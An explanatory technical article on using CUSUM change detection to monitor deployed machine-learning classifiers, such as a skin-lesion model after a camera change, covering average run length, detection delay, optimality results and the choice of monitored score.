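# Detecting distribution shift with CUSUM when the new distribution is unknown

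## The monitoring task and how a detector is scored

Sequential change detection is the statistical problem of detecting, while data are still arriving, that the process behind them has changed. It grew out of factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's charts of the 1920s and 1930s raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. E. S. Page later proposed adding up the evidence from past measurements as well, which detects small changes much sooner (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is still a standard method. Its classical theory assumes that the engineer knows how the measurements behave both before and after a fault. People who run machine-learning models in hospitals and elsewhere want the same kind of alarm, but they usually know only how the data behave before a change.

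The skin lesion classifier in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) illustrates the difficulty. A clinic photographs each suspicious lesion, and the model sorts the photographs into those that need a dermatologist soon and those that can wait. The clinic then replaces its camera without telling the people who maintain the model. The new photographs still look like skin lesions, and the model still returns an answer for each, but no true diagnoses arrive to check the answers against. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that if diagnoses did arrive, nobody would need the model's predictions.

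Changing the camera can change a classifier's labels. Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, photographed the same lesions with three smartphones, each fitted with the same type of magnifying lens, and ran one commercial classifier on all the pictures. The classifier gave the same label on the two iPhones in 72.9% of cases, but on the older iPhone and a Samsung in only 60.3%. Some of this disagreement would occur even between two photographs from the same phone. The classifier's ability to rank cancers above other lesions changed little. For squamous cell carcinoma, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, was between 0.85 and 0.89 on all three phones. One likely reason the labels changed more than the ranking is that a new camera shifts the model's raw scores up or down while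 the cut-offs that turn scores into labels stay the same.

Breast screening provides better evidence of that mechanism. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, the system's mean output on a scale of 0 to 100 was 6.4 for the Philips machine, 16.6 for Siemens and 15.8 for GE. A common cut-off of 23 therefore flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images but only 5.0% of the Philips ones. At that cut-off the system missed 16 cancers that radiologists had found, and 12 of them were on Philips images, which made up only a quarter of the total. One of the six screening sites changed its machine during the study, a real case of what happened at the clinic on Monday. *Diagnostic accuracy,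 fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites also found a shift that called for a new cut-off.

Losses can be larger when several things change together. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier developed on images from dermatologists' magnifying instruments on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every diagnosis equal weight, fell from 74.3% to 54.9%, though the patients differed as well as the cameras. Few makers of such tools have committed to looking for these losses. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan in only 9% of the AI healthcare tools on the US Food and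 Drug Administration's register.

### The stream, the change point and the alarm

Let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ stand for the photographs in order of arrival, or for a *score* that the monitor computes from each one, such as the model's confidence in its answer. This sequence is the *stream*. Up to some unknown moment the observations follow one probability distribution, the *pre-change distribution* $f_0$. From the *change point* $\nu$, here the position of the first photograph that the new camera takes, they follow another, the *post-change distribution* $f_1$:

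$$X_t \sim f_0 \ \text{ for } t < \nu, \qquad X_t \sim f_1 \ \text{ for } t \ge \nu .$$

If the clinic never changes its camera or anything else, $\nu = \infty$.

A detector is a rule that fixes the time $T$ of the alarm. That time must be a *stopping time*, which means that the decision to stop at photograph $n$ may depend on $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and on nothing later. Most detectors keep a running statistic $W_t$ and stop when it first reaches a *threshold* $h$:

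$$T = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t \ge h\}.$$

CUSUM is one way to compute $W_t$, as a sum of evidence that never falls below zero. The scheme also applies to systems whose raw output is much harder to describe than a photograph. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes scoring each exchange between a chatbot and its user for something like reliability or refusal behaviour, then running this kind of rule on the scores.

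The model makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the change is sudden, whereas a lens may gather dust for months. The second, made in the model's basic form, is that the photographs before the change are independent draws from a single $f_0$, which is rarely true in a working clinic. In Cobb and Van Looveren's example, the mix of ages varies through the day, so a morning's photographs never look like a random draw from all the patients. The classifier can handle this variation because it was trained on patients of every age. A detector built on this assumption would still raise alarms, and the staff would soon ignore them.

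### What the monitor's owner can and cannot sample

Before release, the developers have plenty of photographs from the old camera and can set some aside as the *reference sample*, which stands in for $f_0$. If the detector uses the classifier itself, Cobb and Van Looveren advise against building the reference from the classifier's training data. A model tends to be more confident on pictures it was trained on, so the first ordinary day in the clinic could look like a change when compared with such a reference.

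Nothing comparable exists for $f_1$. On the day of release the clinic has not yet bought the new camera, and many other things may change too. A smeared lens, a software update that sharpens every image, or a contract with a hospital whose patients are older would each produce its own $f_1$. The developers could test a few other phones, as Marsden and colleagues did, but a detector designed for those phones would depend on a guess about which change comes first.

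Much of the theory assumes more knowledge than the clinic has. For example, *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) treats $f_0$ as completely known and only $f_1$ as unknown. The clinic has no formula for $f_0$, only a finite set of photographs, and any quirk in how they were collected carries over into the monitor.

Machine-learning researchers sort changes according to which part of the joint distribution of input $x$ and true label $y$ moves:

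- In *covariate shift* the inputs change, so $p(x)$ moves, while the probability of each diagnosis given a photograph, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same.
- In *label shift* the share of each diagnosis, $p(y)$, changes while the photographs belonging to each diagnosis, $p(x \mid y)$, look as they did before.
- In *concept shift* the relation $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes, so that the same photograph now calls for a different answer, for instance after a revision of clinical guidelines.

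Dolin and colleagues use a narrower version of the last definition, in which the input distribution $p(x)$ must also stay unchanged. In the clinic, a monitor that works without labels cannot detect this kind of change, because the distribution of photographs is the same before and after.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) classifies a change of scanner or imaging protocol as covariate shift. The new camera also falls into this category, but only loosely. If it makes all skin look redder, a given shade of red now comes from a paler lesion than before and may indicate a different diagnosis. Real changes often mix types of shift, so a general-purpose detector cannot rely on there being only one.

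### False alarms against delay

With the change point unknown, a detector can fail by raising an alarm when nothing has happened or by taking too long once something has. The usual measure of the first failure is the *average run length* (ARL), the mean time to an alarm when no change ever occurs:

$$\mathrm{ARL}(T) = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T].$$

The subscript $\infty$ marks an expectation under $\nu = \infty$. If the staff restart the monitor after each false alarm, false alarms occur at a rate of $1/\mathrm{ARL}$. For a clinic that takes 40 photographs a day, an ARL of 1,000 means one false alarm every 25 working days on average.

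*Detection delay* is the time from the change point to the alarm. It has no single average, because it depends on when the change comes and on what the detector received beforehand. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, dealt with this by scoring a detector on its worst case:

$$d_\nu=\mathbb{E}_\nu\!\left[\max\{0,\;T-\nu+1\}\,\middle|\,X_1,\dots,X_{\nu-1}\right],\qquad \mathrm{WADD}(T)=\sup_{\nu\ge1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ d_\nu .$$

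In the formula, $T-\nu+1$ counts the photographs from the new camera up to and including the one that sets off the alarm, and the maximum replaces negative values with zero. $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ averages over what happens after a change at $\nu$, with the earlier photographs held fixed. The essential supremum then takes the longest average delay over all possible histories of earlier photographs, ignoring those of probability zero, and the outer supremum takes the longest over all dates for the change. Moustakides (2008) describes this as the worst average delay given the least favourable observations before the change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, leave out the $+1$, so a delay of 20 in one paper may be 19 in another.

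A bad monitor shows why the worst case matters. Suppose it tracks the average brightness of all photographs since launch and raises an alarm when that average has risen by more than 1 unit, and the new camera adds 2 units to each photograph. Apart from random variation, the average has risen by $2k/(n+k)$ after $n$ old photographs and $k$ new ones, which exceeds 1 only when $k > n$. Detecting a camera change therefore takes 51 new photographs if it comes after 50 old ones, and 10,001 if it comes after 10,000. The monitor looks excellent in a test that puts the change near the start, but its Lorden delay is infinite because the delay grows without limit as the change comes later.

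Some researchers find Lorden's criterion too pessimistic and prefer Moshe Pollak's, $\sup_\nu \mathbb{E}_\nu[T-\nu \mid T \ge \nu]$. It also uses the worst change date, but it averages over the histories that have not yet caused an alarm, so its value never exceeds Lorden's.

Changing the threshold to reduce one kind of failure makes the other worse, as these invented run times illustrate. The same detector runs at a low and a high threshold on five streams where the camera never changes and five where the new camera is in use from the first photograph. Each entry gives the photograph at which the alarm sounds.

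| Stream | Threshold | Alarm times in five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera never changes | low | 40, 90, 150, 220, 500 | 200 |
| Camera never changes | high | 310, 640, 900, 1,150, 2,000 | 1,000 |
| New camera from the start | low | 6, 9, 10, 12, 13 | 10 |
| New camera from the start | high | 13, 17, 20, 22, 28 | 20 |

Raising the threshold multiplies the ARL by five and doubles the delay. Those factors come from the invented numbers, but raising the threshold can't reduce the ARL or the delay whatever the numbers are. The statistic reaches the low threshold no later than the high one, so on any stream, changed or unchanged, a higher threshold can't give an earlier alarm. The extreme settings are useless: a detector that always stops at the first photograph has the shortest possible delay but an ARL of 1, and one that never stops has an infinite ARL but never detects a change.

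Xie and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would speed up detection, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

When both distributions are known, raising the ARL adds fairly little delay. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation in the mean of Gaussian data and found that the worst-case delay grows linearly with the logarithm of the ARL, by 8 observations per unit of natural logarithm. Doubling the time between false alarms therefore adds only about five and a half observations of delay. At an ARL of 1,000, every detector they tried was slowest when the change came at the start, because the statistic is then farthest from the threshold. For a given statistic,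 changing the threshold only trades false alarms against delay. A better statistic can improve both, which is largely the aim of the search for good statistics when $f_1$ is unknown.

A very long ARL therefore doesn't show that a monitor is good. Cobb and Van Looveren want practitioners to be able to set the false alarm rate they will accept, because a detector running at an unknown lower rate is less sensitive to real changes, a tradeoff they didn't choose.

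The ARL is a mean, so it also doesn't show how much run lengths vary. Five runs that end at photographs 10, 10, 10, 10 and 960 have the same average, 200, as the first row of the table, but four clinics in five would get a false alarm on their first morning. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, stresses that an ARL requirement allows many false alarms to happen early. It also allows a false alarm to be certain in the long run, which a limit on the anytime false-alarm probability would rule out.

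### Why one test, or a look back, does not do the job

Dolin and colleagues describe monitoring as a comparison between two dates. The analyst collects one sample before deployment and another later, computes a statistic that measures how far apart they are, and rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal if the statistic exceeds a critical value. This *two-sample test* controls the probability of a false alarm. When the distributions are equal, a 5% test declares a difference one time in twenty, which is adequate for a yearly audit.

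The clinic needs an answer after every photograph, or at least every evening, but the 5% false rejection rate applies to one planned test. Repeating the test raises the chance of a false rejection, and the increase is hard to work out because the results can be strongly correlated. If the monitor compares the reference sample with the latest $w$ photographs after each new one, consecutive tests share all but one of their observations. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that no simple rule converts the error rate of the single test into a statement about $T$.

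A sequential detector never accepts that nothing has changed. It either raises an alarm or waits for the next photograph, so it is scored by waiting times instead of the error probabilities used for a single test.

*Offline* change-point analysis uses the complete record. Given a year of stored photographs, the analyst asks whether the distribution changed and, if so, on which day. Because the analyst has data from well after the change, the estimated date is often more accurate than a live monitor's. The method is useful for investigating what went wrong, but it cannot warn the clinic in the week of the change, because most of the data it relies on do not yet exist.

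## How CUSUM works when both distributions are known

Suppose the clinic knows both $f_0$ and $f_1$ exactly. CUSUM has its strongest guarantees in this case, and many methods for an unknown $f_1$ keep the CUSUM recursion and change only its inputs.

In a simple example, the clinic records one score per photograph, scaled so that the old camera's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$. The new camera raises the mean by one standard deviation, so its scores follow $N(1,1)$.

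### From a likelihood ratio to a running sum

The likelihood ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ measures how much more probable a score $x$ is with the new camera than with the old one. Its logarithm is the increment, the evidence that one photograph adds:

$$z_i = \log\frac{f_1(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)}, \qquad \text{here}\quad z_i = -\tfrac12 (X_i-1)^2+\tfrac12 X_i^2 = X_i - \tfrac12 .$$

A score of 1.4 therefore adds 0.9, and a score of 0.2 takes away 0.3. If the clinic suspected that the camera changed at photograph $k$, the evidence for that date after $n$ photographs would be $z_k + \dots + z_n$. Since it has no particular date in mind, it tries them all and keeps the largest sum. It also allows $k=n+1$, which means that no change has happened yet and gives an empty sum of zero:

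$$W_n = \max_{1\le k\le n+1}\ \sum_{i=k}^{n} z_i .$$

Computed this way, the statistic would need every past score, and the work would grow with each photograph. But every sum that starts at $k \le n$ contains $z_n$, so $z_n$ comes out of the maximum, and what remains is the previous day's statistic:

$$W_n=\max\Big\{0,\; z_n+\max_{1\le k\le n}\sum_{i=k}^{n-1} z_i\Big\}=\max\{0,\;W_{n-1}+z_n\},\qquad W_0=0 .$$

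This is Page's recursion. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, attribute much of CUSUM's popularity to it, because the monitor stores a single number and does the same small amount of work for each observation. Here it runs on twelve invented scores, with the new camera in use from photograph 5:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
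| Score | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Increment | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| $W_n$ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

With a threshold of $h=5$, CUSUM raises an alarm at photograph 12, the eighth from the new camera. The sum also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened. It was last zero after photograph 2, so the starting point that maximises the evidence is photograph 3. This is two photographs too early because an ordinary score of 1.1 from the old camera happened to look like a score from the new camera.

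### Why the sum stays low and then climbs

The mean of the increment, the drift of the statistic, depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easily data from one distribution reveal that they do not come from another. For two densities $p$ and $q$ it is the mean, under $p$, of the difference between their logarithms:

$$D(p\|q)=\int \big(\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)\big)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

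The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The drift is therefore negative before the change, at $-D(f_0\|f_1)$, and positive after it, at $+D(f_1\|f_0)$. In the example both divergences equal $\tfrac12$, so on average each photograph from the old camera lowers the sum by $\tfrac12$ and each one from the new camera raises it by the same amount.

Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would delay detection. After 1,000 photographs from the old camera, the plain sum $S_n=z_1+\dots+z_n$ would be near $-500$, and it would take about 1,000 photographs from the new camera to bring it back to zero. The brightness monitor that averaged everything since launch had the same defect. Xie and colleagues give an equivalent form of CUSUM, $W_n = S_n-\min_{0\le k\le n}S_k$, which is the height of the plain sum above its lowest point so far. CUSUM avoids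 the delay because it measures the rise from that lowest point, however long the quiet period was.

Because $W$ never falls below zero, the worst history for Lorden's criterion is one that leaves $W$ at exactly zero when the change comes. If two copies of the statistic receive the same later scores, the copy that starts higher never falls below the other, so it reaches the threshold no later. $W$ is also zero on the first day, so Lorden's worst-case delay for CUSUM equals the mean time to an alarm when the new camera is in use from the first photograph. A single calculation or simulation gives this value.

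### A floor under the ARL and a ceiling on the delay

A few lines are enough to show that a threshold of $h$ gives an ARL of at least $e^h$. Write $L_i=e^{z_i}$ for the likelihood ratio of photograph $i$. With the old camera in use its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[L_i]=\int f_0(x)\,\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx=\int f_1(x)\,dx=1 .$$

Now add up the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates instead of taking the largest. The result is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which is a rival detector in its own right:

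$$R_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\prod_{i=k}^{n}L_i=(1+R_{n-1})\,L_n,\qquad R_0=0 .$$

Because $L_n$ has mean 1 and is independent of the past, the expected value of $R_n$ given the past is $1+R_{n-1}$. So $R_n-n$ is a martingale, a process with no tendency to rise or fall, and its mean stays at zero at any stopping time with a fixed upper limit. At the alarm one of the terms of $R_T$ equals $e^{W_T}$, which is at least $e^h$. Stopping at the alarm or at photograph $n$, whichever comes first, therefore gives

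$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\infty[\min(T,n)]=\mathbb{E}_\infty[R_{\min(T,n)}]\;\ge\;e^h\,P_\infty(T\le n).$$

If the probability on the right tends to 1 as $n$ grows, the ARL is at least $e^h$. If it does not, the monitor has a positive chance of never raising an alarm, and the ARL is infinite.

The same line also implies that the chance of a false alarm within the first $n$ photographs is at most $n e^{-h}$, because $\min(T,n)$ is at most $n$. Ramdas proves this bound for every e-detector, a class of evidence processes that includes $R_n$. The bound rules out the monitor that has a good ARL but goes off on the first morning in four clinics out of five. With $h=\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, a clinic that takes 40 photographs a day has at most a 4% chance of a false alarm on its first day.

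The delay needs only Wald's identity: the mean of a sum of independent terms, stopped at a stopping time with finite mean, is the mean of one term multiplied by the mean number of terms. With the new camera in use from the start, $\mathbb{E}_1[S_T]=D(f_1\|f_0)\,\mathbb{E}_1[T]$. The statistic $W_T$ is never below the plain sum $S_T$, and at the alarm it equals $h$ plus an overshoot, the amount by which the last increment carries it past the threshold. Hence

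$$\mathbb{E}_1[T]\;\le\;\frac{h+\mathbb{E}_1[\text{overshoot}]}{D(f_1\|f_0)} .$$

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the overshoot matters little when the threshold $h$ is high, because the mean overshoot approaches a constant as $h$ grows. The crossing time is then approximately $h$ divided by the mean increment.

Together the two bounds relate detection delay to the false alarm rate. Setting $h=\ln\gamma$ guarantees an ARL of $\gamma$ and gives a delay of about $\ln\gamma/D(f_1\|f_0)$. For a shift of half a standard deviation the divergence is $0.5^2/2=1/8$, which accounts for the 8 extra observations per unit of log ARL that Halme and Koivunen found by simulation. In the running example the divergence is $\tfrac12$, so each unit of log ARL adds about 2 photographs to the delay.

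### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden showed in 1971 that, among all stopping rules with an ARL of at least $\gamma$, the smallest possible worst-case delay is $\ln\gamma/D(f_1\|f_0)$, up to a factor that tends to 1 as $\gamma$ grows, and that CUSUM attains it. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes how he treated CUSUM as a collection of tests, one starting at every photograph, each of which stops if the evidence since its start reaches $h$. When nothing has changed, if each test has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever stopping, the earliest stop among them comes after at least $1/\alpha$ photographs on average, and for CUSUM $\alpha=e^{-h}$. After a change, the mean delay of the earliest stop is no longer than that of the test that started at the change.

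Lorden's result applies in the limit of very rare false alarms. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal without taking this limit. For every $\gamma\ge 1$, if the threshold makes CUSUM's ARL exactly $\gamma$, then no stopping rule with an ARL of at least $\gamma$ has a smaller Lorden delay.

Xie and colleagues note that the exactly optimal recursion is $W_n=\max\{W_{n-1},0\}+z_n$, which applies the floor to the previous value instead of the new one. The two versions are equal whenever they are above zero, so with a positive threshold they raise alarms at the same time. The difference matters only when the ARL is so short that it requires a threshold of zero or below.

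CUSUM's optimality depends on the criterion, though. Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out that no procedure with a given ARL minimises the mean delay for every possible change date. CUSUM is faster than the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure when the change comes early and slower when it comes late. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) found the same pattern for a shift in a Gaussian mean. CUSUM did better in the worst case, while Shiryaev–Roberts did better when the change came long after monitoring began and the monitor had restarted after each false alarm. A clinic that expects to keep one camera for years could reasonably choose either.

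### The running example in numbers

The bounds show how ARL and delay behave as $h$ grows but are too loose for choosing a threshold. The statistician David Siegmund's 1985 approximation is much closer. For increments with standard deviation 1 and mean $m$ it is

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\approx\frac{e^{-2mb}+2mb-1}{2m^2},\qquad b=h+1.166 .$$

The formula comes from replacing the sum with a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, that has the same drift $m$ and variance and reflects at zero. The mean time to the alarm from height $w$, written $g(w)$, satisfies $\tfrac12 g''+m g'=-1$, with $g'(0)=0$ at the reflecting floor and $g(b)=0$ at the threshold. Solving for $g(0)$ gives the expression above. A real sum moves in jumps and overshoots both the threshold and the floor, which Siegmund allowed for by raising the threshold by 1.166 standard deviations. When the drift is exactly zero, the formula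 gives $b^2$.

At $h=5$, $b=6.166$. Before the change, $m=-\tfrac12$ and the ARL is $(e^{6.166}-6.166-1)/0.5\approx 938$ photographs. After the change, $m=+\tfrac12$ and the delay is $(e^{-6.166}+6.166-1)/0.5\approx 10.3$ photographs. A clinic that takes 40 photographs a day would get a false alarm about once every 23 working days and detect the new camera within a morning.

These values are very accurate. The documentation for Knoth's R function *xcusum.arl*, which solves the exact equation numerically, lists an ARL of 117.4 at $h=3$, where Siegmund's formula gives 118.6. With a true mean of 0.5, and hence no drift, the documentation lists 17.35 and the formula gives 17.36. At $h=5$, the statistical software company JMP reports 465 for a chart that looks for shifts in both directions. Each direction accounts for half of the false alarms, so 465 corresponds to about 931 for one direction,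 compared with 938 from Siegmund's formula. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses Siegmund's approximation because it is simple.

At $h=5$, the $e^h$ bound guarantees an ARL of only 148, less than a sixth of the true value. An engineer who wants an ARL of 1,000 and relies on the bound would set $h=\ln 1000\approx 6.9$. The true ARL at that threshold is about 6,400, and the delay is about 14 photographs. A threshold of 5.06 would have given an ARL of 1,000 with a delay of 10.5 photographs.

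The bound is loose because the last step of the proof replaces $R_T$ by $e^h$, which discards the overshoot and the evidence for every start date but one. In this example the true ARL at high thresholds is about $2e^{1.166}\approx 6.4$ times the bound. For a mean shift of $\delta$ standard deviations the factor is about $2e^{1.166\delta}/\delta^2$, so it grows as the shift gets smaller. At half a standard deviation it is about 14, and setting the threshold from the bound adds about 21 photographs to the delay. However, the bound holds for any pair of distributions, with no approximation.

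### When the guess about the new camera is wrong

In practice we use a guess $\tilde f_1$ for $f_1$, and after the change the scores follow a distribution $g$ that may differ from it. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, show that the guarantee on false alarms holds even when the guess is wrong. The proof above used only the fact that $\tilde f_1/f_0$ has mean 1 under $f_0$, which is true of any density $\tilde f_1$ that is zero wherever $f_0$ is zero.

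The guess affects the delay, because the drift after the change becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\log\frac{\tilde f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right]=D(g\|f_0)-D(g\|\tilde f_1).$$

After the change, the sum rises on average only if the true new distribution is closer, in KL divergence, to the guess than to the old distribution. Suppose the clinic prepared for a shift of 1 but the new camera shifts the mean by only 0.4. The true distribution's divergence is $0.4^2/2=0.08$ from the old distribution and $0.6^2/2=0.18$ from the guess, so the drift is $0.08-0.18=-0.1$. The sum still tends downward, but more slowly than before the change.

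Siegmund's formula shows what this does to a detector that uses the increment $x-0.5$:

| True mean of the scores | Drift | Mean time to alarm, $h=5$ | Mean time to alarm, $h=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | −0.5 | 938 | 141,000 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 142 | 2,070 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 60 | 305 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 38 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 17 | 37 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay when the guess is right, but at a shift of 0.4 it multiplies the delay by about five, from 60 photographs to 305, and at $h=15$ the delay passes 1,000. The drift is negative at this shift, so an alarm requires a chance run of high scores, just as a false alarm does, and the wait for such a run grows exponentially with $h$. The delay grows like $e^{0.2h}$ and the ARL like $e^h$, so the delay increases with roughly the fifth root of the ARL instead of its logarithm. The detector is still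 of some use at a low threshold, where the delay of 60 photographs is far shorter than the ARL of 938.

An error in $f_0$ causes problems before the change. If the old camera's scores really had a mean of 0.6, the drift would be $+0.1$ before any change, and at $h=5$ the mean time to a false alarm would be 26 photographs. The $e^h$ bound would not apply, because the likelihood ratio would not have mean 1. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) illustrates both failures with simulated streams that change at observation 250. A positive drift before the change requires a very large threshold, and a negative drift after it makes the detection delay very long.

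One remedy is to design for the smallest shift worth detecting. A mean shift of $\delta$ gives the log-likelihood ratio $\delta(x-\delta/2)$. Dividing by $\delta$ leaves the increment $x-k$, where $k=\delta/2$ is the allowance, and rescales the threshold. The slides of the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) give the usual advice: a small $k$ suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones. For two detectors with the same ARL of about 938, Siegmund's formula puts numbers on the choice:

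| Detector | Delay, true shift 0.4 | Delay, true shift 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for 1 ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) | 60 | 10.3 |
| Designed for 0.4 ($k=0.2$, $h=9.8$) | 42.5 | 12.9 |

Guessing too high delays detection by 17 or 18 photographs when the shift is small, but guessing too low delays it by fewer than 3 when the shift is large, so a clinic in doubt should guess low. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) proves a formal version of this advice. When the distributions belong to known families that satisfy certain conditions, a CUSUM built on the least favourable pair, roughly the two members hardest to tell apart, has the best worst-case performance over the families. For upward shifts of at least 0.4, this means designing for a shift of 0.4. Such a detector is slower than one built on the true distributions. In this example, if the true shift is 1, it is slower by a factor that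 approaches 1.56 at high thresholds.

No choice of allowance helps if the shift goes the other way. If the new camera lowers the mean to $-1$, the increment $x-0.5$ has a drift of $-1.5$, and alarms become rarer than they were before the change. At $h=5$, the mean wait for an alarm exceeds 20 million photographs, or some two thousand years at 40 a day.

### Watching both directions

The standard answer is to run two sums side by side, one for increases and one for decreases, as bookdown's *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets out:

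$$C^+_n=\max\{0,\;C^+_{n-1}+X_n-k\},\qquad C^-_n=\max\{0,\;C^-_{n-1}-X_n-k\}.$$

The alarm sounds when either sum reaches $h$. Two sums give two chances of a false alarm, so the ARL falls. SAS's *CUSUMARL Function* gives the combined ARL as $1/\mathrm{ARL}=1/\mathrm{ARL}_++1/\mathrm{ARL}_-$. In the running example each side has an ARL of 938, so the combined ARL is 469, close to the 465 that JMP computed. To bring the combined ARL back to 1,000, each side needs an ARL of 2,000, which takes a threshold of about 5.75. This raises the delay for a shift of 1 in either direction from 10.5 photographs to 11.8.

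The two sums still respond mainly to changes in the mean. If the new camera kept the mean at 0 but halved the standard deviation of the scores, both sums would keep drifting downward at the old rate, with less noise to push them up. At $h=5$, the average wait for an alarm would be more than a billion photographs.

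## Choosing what to monitor: inputs, outputs or errors

The running example assumed that the clinic already had a score and knew how a new camera would change it. A real clinic must first choose the score, and that choice limits which changes it can detect. If a change leaves the score's distribution the same, the drift of the statistic stays negative and the alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would. Computing a score can discard evidence of a change but never add any, so the KL divergence between the score's old and new distributions is at most the divergence between the old and new distributions of the photographs. This favours scores that keep as much information from the photograph as possible. But the clinic wants an alarm when the classifier gets worse, and a score that keeps everything will also respond to harmless changes.

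### What each stream can reveal

Raw features are the pixels or simple summaries of them, such as average brightness. The pixels together can reveal any change in $p(x)$, such as one caused by a new camera, a smeared lens or an older group of patients, but not a pure concept shift. A single summary reveals much less because, for example, a camera that reddens the skin may not change average brightness. Monitoring all the pixels requires comparing distributions over thousands of dimensions, usually with kernel distances.

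An embedding is the list of numbers, often a few hundred, that an inner layer of a neural network computes from an image. Monitoring it can detect changes in the features the network extracts but misses other changes in the image. If the embedding comes from the classifier's last inner layer, the missed changes matter little for predictions, because the classifier computes them from that embedding alone. Accuracy can still fall if the diagnoses for images with the same embeddings change.

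The model's confidence is a single number and costs nothing to collect. In the breast-screening data, where the mean output differed widely between makes of machine, a CUSUM on the output would quickly have detected a switch. But confidence can also stay the same while accuracy falls. Suppose the clinic's classifier gives every photograph a score of 0.9 or 0.1 and flags the high ones as urgent. For each 100 photographs:

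| Camera | Scored 0.9 | Scored 0.1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50, of which 45 are urgent | 50, of which 5 are urgent | 90% |
| New | 50, of which 30 are urgent | 50, of which 20 are urgent | 60% |

The new camera quadruples the number of missed urgent lesions, but half the photographs still score 0.9 and the other half 0.1. No detector that uses only these scores, or the labels derived from them, can detect the change at any threshold. A detector that monitors the pixels might, because the pictures differ, but it might also raise an alarm for a new camera that left accuracy at 90%. If a revised guideline had caused the same fall in accuracy, a detector would need the true diagnoses to find it.

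When diagnoses are available, the score can be the loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its mean rises from 0.1 to 0.4. With both rates known, each error adds $\ln 4\approx1.39$ to the CUSUM and each correct answer subtracts 0.41. The divergence is 0.31 per photograph, so at an ARL of 1,000 the delay is roughly $\ln 1000/0.31\approx 22$ diagnoses. If the clinic obtains a diagnosis for one photograph in ten, those 22 diagnoses take 220 photographs, which is more than a week of work, plus the wait for laboratory results. The clinic must also choose the lesions at random, because if it biopsies only flagged lesions, the losses will never include a missed cancer. An average loss also hides changes that cancel out, such as more errors on dark skin and fewer on light.

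### Any shift or a harmful one

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, and that classifying the shift as covariate or label shift does not determine this. In one of their examples, points in a plane belong to two classes centred at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, each with unit variance, and the share of the second class falls from 70% to 30%. A monitor of the inputs would detect this easily, but the best classifier for the old mix misclassifies only 2.1% of the old points and 3.0% of the new ones. If the centres are instead $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, as in their later simulations, the classes overlap more, and the same change of mix raises the error rate from 13.9% to 22.1%. If an increase of up to five percentage points is tolerable, only the second shift should raise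 an alarm.

How bad a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Shifting the digit within the frame looks the mildest of the distortions they tried, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate beyond their tolerance. When they added fog to photographs of objects, only the heaviest of three levels consistently did harm.

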